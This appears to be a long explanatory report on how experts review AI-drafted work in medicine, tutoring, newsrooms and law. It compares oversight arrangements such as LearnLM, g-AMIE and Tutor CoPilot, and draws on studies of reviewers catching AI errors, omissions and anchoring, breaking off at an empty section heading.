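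LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of them unchanged, and 76.4 percent with at most two characters changed. Eedi's earlier press release gives the second figure as 82.3 percent. Neither document explains the discrepancy, but Eedi probably added percentages of the changed drafts to a percentage of all drafts. Of the 926 drafts that tutors changed, 5.5 percent had one character changed and 2.4 percent had two. Adding both to 74.4 gives exactly 82.3. But they amount to about 73 messages, or 2.0 percent of all 3,617, which brings the total to 76.4 percent.

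Tutors made 44.3 percent of their edits to adjust the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the right answer, so tutors stepped in to let the pupil move on. Another 33.6 percent of edits made a message clearer or better suited to the facts or context, and 19.5 percent changed its tone, for example by removing emojis that a tutor thought looked fake. One tutor liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions. Most of the edits concerned how to teach a particular pupil, and checking only for false statements would have missed the reasons for them.

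The error audit found five factual errors and no harmful content. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. That edit changed only one character, so it counts as minimal even though it corrected the mathematics.

According to the LearnLM Team, the five errors make up 0.1 percent of all the drafts. However, the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited or rewritten. Any false statement that a tutor approved without noticing would be among the 2,691 unchanged drafts, which this search did not cover. The audit therefore shows that tutors caught at least five errors, but it does not measure how many they missed.

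The tutors' review was probably easier than a doctor's because each draft was a line or two about a question with a known answer, and the tutor could read the conversation that led to the draft. A long reply to a patient contains more claims, and there is often no known answer to check them against.

Under this arrangement, the expert still spends time on every message. In a small exercise after the trial, six tutors worked with colleagues who played pupils. Supervised sessions took longer than unassisted ones (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but a tutor could run about 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. The researchers estimate that this would raise a tutor's output from about 35 to 41 sessions an hour. The whole gain comes from handling more pupils at once, which leaves less attention for each draft.

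### Gathering information without giving advice

Another option is to let the AI talk freely with the patient but forbid it to give medical advice until a physician has authorised that advice. Vedadi and colleagues built such a system, g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. They define medical advice as any diagnosis, or any recommendation about treatment, tests or lifestyle, tailored to the individual patient.

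One part of the system interviews the patient by text chat. It collects the main complaint and the medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, and asks further questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct any mistakes.

A separate guardrail agent, which is the same language model with different instructions, checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. It is not always clear what counts as individual advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations and agreed on 80 percent of them. The guardrail model matched about 96 percent of a set of final labels, which were based on the two students who agreed most.

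After the interview, the system writes a SOAP note, which follows a standard format for physicians' notes. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (next steps). The system writes the first two parts from the conversation, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then drafts a message to the patient. This order follows how physicians reason, but it lets an early mistake affect everything after it. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and the assessment then called an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

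The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten physicians. It shows the full conversation, the note and the message to the patient side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Physicians can do this review at any time after the interview, so nobody has to watch the chat live.

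#### What happened in the simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a SOAP note. Experienced physicians then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing their source, and other physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

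g-AMIE followed the rule about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters judged that it gave no individual advice in 90 percent of consultations, compared with 91.7 percent for that group and 71.7 percent for the early-career physicians. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7 percent of cases, while the two human groups reached 63.3 and 53.3 percent. The reviewing physicians sent its message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases.

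But their edits did not reliably make g-AMIE's work better. They improved its diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The same reviewers' edits to the human clinicians' work improved the diagnoses in 12 cases for the physicians and 10 for the other group. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the recommended tests worse and the recommended follow-up better. The independent raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3 percent of g-AMIE's cases.

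Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. A good draft has less room to improve, so some decline is expected by chance. The reviewers had no training in the task and often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a note is for, since physicians write notes for patients, colleagues and billing departments. And the ratings may not have reflected some of what the reviewers contributed. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added warnings about when a patient needs more urgent care.

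These explanations seem plausible, but the result still suggests that a physician's review can do harm as well as good. In this study, review helped against invented details but, on average, made the list of diagnoses worse.

The review took about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text with a physician, though this comparison is rough because the consultations came from an earlier study. g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' notes, probably because they were longer. Physicians also found the editing mentally demanding.

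This arrangement prevents wrong advice from reaching the patient unless a physician approves it, but it does less to correct a poor interview. g-AMIE asked about 64 percent of the warning signs listed for each case, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two human groups, although even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. If such a system had interviewed the patient with nausea and not asked about pregnancy, the physician could notice the gap in the transcript, but the cockpit would offer only a follow-up consultation as a remedy. When interviewed, physicians asked for more choices, such as calling the patient or ordering a test.

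#### A physician watching live

In another AMIE study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. This version was allowed to tentatively mention possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician. As a different safeguard, a physician watched each chat by screen sharing and could stop it if, for example, AMIE seemed likely to cause harm. No chat had to be stopped, but in three cases the physician spoke to the patient, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

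Live supervision catches an error within moments, but it occupies one physician for each conversation. The clinic also relied on a later check by the clinician who saw the patient. That clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read either. Google DeepMind has continued this work with an "AI co-clinician" that would assist patients and doctors under a physician's authority (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026).

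### Advising a less experienced worker

In the arrangements above, an expert checks the AI's work. In Tutor CoPilot, the AI instead offers expert-style advice to a tutor who may be a novice, and the tutor decides what to do with it. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2025) built the tool from recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud as they responded to pupils' mistakes. They used the recordings to steer a language model towards the kinds of decisions the teachers made.

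A tutor chatting with a pupil can press a button to get three suggested replies. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for new ones or pick a different teaching strategy from a list. The pupil never sees the tool, and sees a suggestion only if the tutor sends it. If the tutor ignores the button, the session continues as it would have without the AI.

Wang and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot in 2024 with 783 tutors and more than 1,000 pupils in a school district in the southern United States. Pupils took a short test, or exit ticket, at the end of a session. Of those whose tutor had access to the tool, 66 percent passed, compared with 62 percent of the others. The pass rate rose by 9 points, from 56 to 65 percent, for pupils of lower-rated tutors, and by 7 points for pupils of less experienced tutors. It differed little for pupils of the best tutors.

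The 4-point figure covers every session in which the tutor could have used the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, so tutors probably used it in somewhat less than a third of sessions.

The tool also changed how tutors taught. Those who had it were more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning, and less likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" Pupils did not rate their tutors or sessions more highly, though. Some tutors complained that they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart" for the pupil's grade.

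Tutor CoPilot can prevent errors that the tutor would have made alone, such as giving away the answer after one attempt. Its weak point is that it relies on the tutor to decide when to ask for a suggestion and whether to use it. Someone who needs help to explain the difference between a mean and a median may not notice when a suggested explanation is wrong, and a tutor who does not realise they are explaining something badly has no reason to ask for help. The trial measured pupils' results, which matter most to a school, but these do not show how often tutors rejected bad suggestions. Someone reviewing this arrangement would want to test the suggestions directly, because much of the expertise is built into them before the session starts.

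### Condensing or criticising what the expert wrote

An expert can also do the original work and leave a smaller task to the AI. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how this works at Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper. The newspaper and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre that Trattner directs. Most of the figures are estimates by the newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold.

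Reporters at Bergens Tidende write their own stories, and the newspaper does not currently allow AI to write them. An AI system then produces a short version of each story, which the reporter checks and an editor checks again. Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. Invented facts are very rare, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake through this process.

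The missing main point is an error of omission, which reviewers normally find hard to spot. A reporter who has just finished the story knows what the summary should include and can see at once that the main point is missing. The same knowledge makes the check quick. Vold estimates that it takes less time than writing the summary by hand.

The reporter is less able to catch a mistake that was already in the story. If they misheard a figure in an interview, the summary will repeat it and look correct to them. They may also overlook a sentence that would confuse or mislead readers who don't know the background. The editor, who did not write the story, has a better chance of noticing such a sentence but may not know whether the figure is right.

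VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, uses a longer chain of steps. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model screens the suggestions, then a journalist checks them, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Far more people will read the headline than the story, so a misleading headline can do a lot of damage.

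An AI system can also criticise the expert's work. Suppose the doctor writes to the patient with nausea and then asks an AI system what the reply has left out. The system might point out that the doctor forgot to ask about pregnancy. Because the doctor has already formed a view, the AI's text cannot anchor the first draft. However, this arrangement saves no writing time, and it has its own form of automation bias. A doctor who receives no criticism may assume the reply is complete when both the doctor and the system have missed the same thing.

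### Where the expert's knowledge enters

These arrangements differ in when the expert contributes, in what the person checking already knows, and in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Arrangement | When expert knowledge enters | What the person checking knows before seeing the AI's text | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CataractBot | Before the question and after the answer | Possibly the patient | The patient keeps an unverified answer |
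| LearnLM with a tutor | Between the draft and its release | The conversation so far | The pupil waits |
| g-AMIE | Between the interview and the advice | Nothing about this patient | The patient gets no advice |
| Tutor CoPilot | In the design of the suggestions | The conversation so far | The tutor writes the reply alone |
| Bergens Tidende | Before the AI starts | The whole story | The summary should not run |

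Knowledge that experts add early can serve many people, but it cannot be specific to any of them. A surgeon who approves a paragraph about eye drops helps every later patient who asks, without knowing which of them has an allergy. A reporter's knowledge, by contrast, fits one story and is of no use for the next. This suggests putting general facts into approved sources and saving the expert's attention for whatever depends on the individual case. With CataractBot, however, the logistical questions that coordinators most often ignored were those about individual cases.

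A reviewer's prior knowledge matters most for catching omissions. A reporter can compare the summary with a story they already know. A physician using g-AMIE first meets the patient through material the AI has gathered, and can find a gap only by thinking about what a good interview would have covered. Showing the physician the transcript helps only if they read it. No trial has compared all these arrangements on the same task, so this ranking is inferred from how they work.

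The last column shows how much each arrangement depends on diligence. When an overworked tutor stops responding, the pupil gets frustrated but no unreviewed message goes out, whereas a patient may act on an unchecked answer if an overworked coordinator stops responding. Waiting can also do harm, especially to a patient who needs urgent care, so a hospital should choose the default based on whether a late answer or a wrong one would be worse.

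### Why a fixed list of tasks goes out of date

A simpler approach is to list what people and machines each do better and divide the work accordingly. The American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published the best-known such list in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

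People now use language models for several of the human strengths on that list. In the g-AMIE study, the system reached the right diagnosis more often than clinicians working under the same restrictions. This does not prove that the system is the better diagnostician, since the clinicians had no practice with this unusual way of working and could not examine anyone. But it does make it doubtful that machines should only take the history and leave the diagnosis to people. The study also used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models.

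Other limits come from how an organisation has set up the system. LearnLM could not greet a returning pupil because nobody had given it the record of earlier sessions. CataractBot could not say when an operation would start because it had no access to the hospital's schedule. A list that assigned these tasks to people would be out of date as soon as someone connected the right database, even if the model stayed the same.

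Giving people whatever the machine cannot yet do also means they get the leftover tasks, a drawback Bainbridge saw in process plants. As the model improves, those tasks become rarer and harder.

Some tasks should stay with people even if AI could do them better. For example, a licensed physician authorises g-AMIE's advice because someone has to be accountable for it. But the physician can be accountable for the advice without rewriting all of it. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study helped when they corrected invented details and added warnings, but did harm more often than good when they changed the diagnoses. A hospital using such a system could ask its physicians to focus on the transcript, the facts and the urgency of the case, and to change a diagnosis only when they can name the evidence against it. Whenever the model changes, the hospital would have to measure again which edits help.

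## Whether experts find the errors in a draft

Review protects a patient or client only from the errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers may be better at catching errors of commission, such as a false statement, than errors of omission, where something is missing.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, has examples of both. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The legal equivalent is a brief that misstates what a court decided.

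In another consultation from the audit, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a prescription and didn't mention allergies. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings may ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

Some errors belong to both kinds. A doctor in the audit prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note left out the number of tablets and gave the dose as "500mg up to four times daily", which halved the maximum dose.

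### How often AI-written notes are wrong

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a clinical note for the doctor to sign. They ran 142 consultations through them, none with a real patient. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

One AI model went through every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important enough to pursue, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all the notes. Because several findings can describe the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. The five largest groups were as follows.

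| Type of failure | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy |
| Invented identity | 93 | A man who gives his name as John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note contains the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
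| Invented examinations | 42 | The note of a telephone call describes a rash as if the doctor had examined it |

The aspirin allergy is probably the most dangerous of these examples, because the patient had chest pain and a doctor relying on the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The invented names and dates may be less common in practice, because the products in the audit had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply such details. Without those two groups, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8 percent.

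Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and a clinician who had no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted as real errors all 13 findings in their samples that the models had rejected. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error someone points out.

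The error rate depends on the standard for what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient instead of strict in confirming possible errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, 28 to 97 percent of the notes in that sample had a failure. Differences of this size could explain why omissions made up 23 percent of the errors in this audit but 54 to 86 percent in earlier ones. Fox and colleagues also cite a company's study of its own product, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of AI notes and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2 percent. The clinicians may have overlooked errors, or the software may have flagged trivial ones.

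Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *For the record* reports invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes, and omissions of 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. A low rate per sentence can still mean that many notes contain an error. If inventions were spread evenly and independently, a note of 30 sentences would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). The researchers classed 44 percent of the invented sentences as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions.

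Notes written by people are also an imperfect standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with the consultation transcripts. An AI-run check found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### Whether a reader can find what is missing

All these figures describe notes before a doctor has reviewed them. Williams argues that because nothing in a draft shows what is missing, a reviewer can only find out what the draft should contain by redoing the work.

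An omission often leaves evidence in the draft. For their paper on omissions, Fox and colleagues had AI models delete single facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Real omissions can leave similar evidence. For example, if a note advises a patient on gastroenteritis but gives no diagnosis, a reader can see that something is missing. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. The radiologists found 62 percent on average, with individual rates from 42 to 92 percent.

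Other omissions leave no trace in the draft. If a patient mentions chest pain and the note covers only a sore knee, the note may still read well. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

The second step is correct for an omission that leaves no trace, but reviewers often already have the knowledge they need. A doctor who held the consultation remembers the chest pain. A lawyer with twenty years in one field may know its leading cases without looking them up. A form can also help, because an empty box marked "allergies" shows the reader that something is missing.

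A reviewer can compare a draft with its source, which usually takes less work than writing a new draft. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who reviewed AI-written medical summaries found 50.4 percent of the omissions unaided. When software marked source passages that seemed important and missing from the summary, the clinicians themselves found 60.3 percent, and the clinicians and software together found 79.0 percent. These results come from only 75 reviews, but they suggest that a reviewer with the source can find many omissions and will still miss many.

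A reviewer who redoes the work may not notice what a draft left out either. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found six omissions. Of the 36 notes the physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 (58 percent) left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were not very important, but it could also mean that doctors and AI systems tend to overlook the same things.

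Experts also disagree about what counts as an omission. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Software had selected the ten strongest candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.84. A reviewer who does not flag an omission may therefore have read carelessly, or may have seen no need to include the item.

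As Williams says, reading a draft on its own is a poor way to find omissions, but it is also a poor way to find many errors of commission. For example, a mistaken "nifedipine" in a medication list looks fine until someone compares it with what the patient said.

### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch both kinds of error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, all with AI-drafted replies, and could edit the replies before sending them.

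Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about a stomach virus for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

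Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each draft without edits. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least 20 percent must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would have concluded that those physicians had reviewed the drafts carefully.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, which seems to count against the idea that omissions are much harder to find. The physicians had the patient's message as well as the draft, so they could use their medical training to recognise the child's symptoms. The result does not show that they would notice a missing fact found only in a record they had not opened. Four drafts are also too few to compare kinds of error reliably.

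Nineteen of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 percent trusted them, and 80 percent agreed that they reduced mental workload. Seventy percent considered the drafts accurate, and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. Since only one physician had corrected all four errors, at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts safe had released a faulty one. Users' satisfaction with a drafting tool is therefore very weak evidence that their review makes it safe.

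The simulation included 20 physicians, so its catch rates are imprecise. Five catches out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 47 percent. But the sample is large enough to rule out the possibility that physicians like these normally catch 80 percent of such errors. If they did, the chance that seven or fewer out of 20 would catch a given error would be less than 1 in 50,000.

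It is less clear why they missed so many. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so there is no way to tell how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without one. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but so are fatigue and the difficulty of the cases. The physicians may have been less careful because they had no real patients to protect, but they also knew they were in a study and may have read more closely than they would at the end of a working day.

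### Where reviewers did better

In Song and colleagues' study, one of the 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six emergency physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds per note with the AI drafts, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand.

These physicians had an advantage over those in Biro and colleagues' simulation. They had written their own notes on the same cases before a break of only an hour, so they knew a good deal about each patient's treatment. Most doctors who edit a discharge note have just treated the patient and know at least as much, but a doctor who answers a message from a colleague's patient may know much less.

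The result still rests on one invented passage. Even for that passage, five out of six is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians added the six missing items when they edited the drafts, so the study gives no catch rate for omissions.

The physicians' editing also had drawbacks. Independent raters scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 compared with 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 compared with 4.38), although editing did make the notes more concise. Like the reviewers who worsened some of g-AMIE's diagnoses, a physician can remove a serious error from a draft but make the rest slightly worse.

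Review also worked well for notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These errors may be easier to find than a language model's, because a wrongly transcribed word often makes the sentence nonsensical, while a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them.

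Experts seem to find more errors when that is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged every error they found in radiology reports, without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors. Some of the logged errors may not have been planted, so these numbers are not exact catch rates, but they suggest that the radiologists found most of the errors and raised few false alarms.

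The radiologists often disagreed with the researchers about which errors mattered. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded as insignificant 71 percent of the invented findings they logged. If a doctor sees an invented detail, judges it minor and leaves it in the note, an outsider might record that as a miss.

Doctors have other things to do besides looking for errors, and may not read every draft closely. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These users said they checked an average of 70.3 percent of the outputs line by line, and 64.3 percent of the users said they had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check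 less, although the survey cannot show which caused which.

Incomplete checking limits how many errors even a skilled reviewer can catch. Suppose a doctor finds 80 percent of errors when reading closely, but reads only 70 percent of drafts that way and catches nothing in the rest. The doctor would catch 56 percent of errors overall. The share of drafts read closely may well be lower than the survey suggests, since people have reason to overstate how carefully they check.

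### Planted errors in other professions

Experts can miss most errors in a text even when no AI system helped write it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. Peer reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is new and important, so they may spend little time looking for mistakes. Still, the result suggests that automation bias may not explain every missed error in an AI draft.

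Warning people about errors is not enough either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals AI-generated analyses of marketing data with plain-language explanations. They repeatedly told participants that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to identify any. Participants still often missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Virk and Liu then divided the analyses into clear steps and listed alternatives for each decision. This helped, but participants often struggled to reason through them. The participants knew about marketing but not data analysis, so the findings apply more to reviewers working outside their expertise than to experts in general.

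Programmers can check a draft by running it, which doctors and lawyers cannot do. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study in which 917 students received AI-generated code, some of it with planted bugs. Most of the bugs were small changes, such as a different number or operator, that resembled mistakes a student might meet in practice. Students succeeded in 89.6 percent of all sessions, but that figure includes sessions without a planted bug, so it does not measure how often they caught the bugs, and professionals were not tested. Still, a failed test alerts a programmer to an error, while a doctor reviewing a letter with the wrong dose gets no such warning.

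AI can also narrow a reviewer's search. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers looked for problems that researchers had planted in code, and some started from an automated review. Those developers usually kept the problems it listed but found barely any others. Overall, developers found no more of the planted problems with an automated review than by hand. AI systems are much stronger now than in 2024, but even a better list could keep reviewers from finding the problems it leaves out.

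Translators who correct machine translations do similar work to doctors who edit AI drafts, and they can normally check the draft against the original text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how professional translators and experts in natural language processing, the computing field that deals with human language, handled a machine's own errors. Translators corrected 54 percent of the mistranslated passages, changed 9 percent without fixing them and left 37 percent as they were. The computing experts corrected 72 percent and left 19 percent unchanged. Both groups also introduced errors into passages that had been correct (26 for the translators and 33 for the computing experts). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but both left a substantial share of the errors in place even though they had the source text.

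The evidence on lawyers comes from errors that nobody stopped before they reached court. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed from other drafts, so the share they catch is unknown. The count also leaves out errors of omission. A judge can discover that a cited case does not exist, but a missing precedent that would have been useful may go unnoticed.

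Liu and colleagues also planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but to test AI systems, not lawyers. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure. Courts therefore rely on careful review by lawyers with little direct evidence that it catches these errors.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the errors as drafts get better and errors become rarer. This idea comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. People miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. For example, an airport screener will tend to catch a larger share of the weapons if one bag in two contains a weapon than if one bag in a hundred does,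 even when the weapons are equally easy to see.

Two changes in behaviour could produce this effect. People may demand stronger evidence before they report a target, because they have learned that most bags are harmless. This is a shift in response bias, and the calculation with β showed that it can be a sensible response to rare errors. People may also stop searching sooner. A doctor who finds nothing wrong in the first three paragraphs of a long draft might skim the last one and never see the evidence of an error there.

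According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues thought that the physicians in their simulation may similarly have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They could not test this idea because every physician received the same mixture of drafts. Faulty drafts were also not rare in the simulation, making up four of the 18 (22 percent).

Song and colleagues' study offers a small piece of evidence against a low-prevalence effect. Only one of the 50 discharge drafts contained an invention, yet five of the six physicians removed it. This shows that reviewers can catch a rare error when they know the case well. A low-prevalence effect is still possible, since all six might have caught the invention if inventions had been more common.

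A doctor reading a draft also has to watch for wrong doses, missing questions and outdated advice all at once, while someone screening images looks for only a few kinds of object. Some of these errors may be much rarer than others. In the audit of AI scribes, nearly a third of the notes had some failure, but a doctor could correct invented dates every week and go for months without seeing a false allergy. It is unknown whether frequent small errors keep a reviewer alert to rare dangerous ones or draw attention away from them.

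The evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from other tasks, so it is an inference that the effect applies to AI drafts. To test it, researchers could plant the same errors in drafts for two groups of doctors, but mix in many more drafts without errors for one group. If the effect applies, that group would catch fewer of the planted errors. None of the experiments on doctors, programmers or translators described above made this comparison.

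## What the expert's own judgement adds

An expert who reads every word of a draft may still approve one that contains errors, because the draft can change what the expert thinks. How much a review adds therefore depends on how independent the expert's judgement is of the AI system's, and on which of the two is better at the task.

### Anchoring and inattention

Anchoring occurs when seeing a draft pulls the reviewer's own judgement towards it. An inattentive reviewer, by contrast, never takes in the draft or the evidence against it. Suppose the draft reply to the patient with nausea blames her acid-reflux drug. An inattentive doctor skims it and presses "send". An anchored doctor reads the message, the draft and the record, and considers pregnancy, but decides that the drug is the more likely cause. Without the draft, the same doctor would have thought pregnancy more likely. Slower reading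 could help the inattentive doctor, but it is less likely to help the anchored one, who has already read everything.

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure this pull as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. An expert who first estimated 40 percent, saw an AI estimate of 60 percent and settled on 50 would give the AI estimate a weight of 0.5, the same as their own. The AI estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

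Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half is usually sensible when it and the expert's estimate are independent and of similar quality, and the AI's help improved the pathologists' performance overall. Harm arises when experts give wrong advice more weight than it deserves. Rosbach and colleagues recorded a rate of about 7 percent for reversals in which an expert who had been right alone then followed the AI's wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse. Some reversals may be ordinary variation, since two estimates made weeks apart often differ anyway.

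### Why a second opinion needs independent errors

Anchoring matters because the more a second opinion's errors overlap with the first's, the less protection it adds. Suppose two people check the same drafts and each misses 20 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of the errors will get past both (0.2 × 0.2), so the second checker catches four fifths of what the first missed. If they miss the same errors, 20 percent still get through. Real pairs will mostly fall in between, because some errors are hard for anyone to see and people with the same training tend to have the same gaps.

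An AI draft can make two checkers' judgements less independent. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists judged 658 cases with and without an AI tool. With the tool, their accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent, and their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the rise in agreement must come from the extra correct answers, since people who are right agree with each other, but some may come from the pathologists having seen the same AI output. If a hospital asks a second pathologist to confirm a diagnosis and both have seen that output, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

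### Physicians who receive wrong advice

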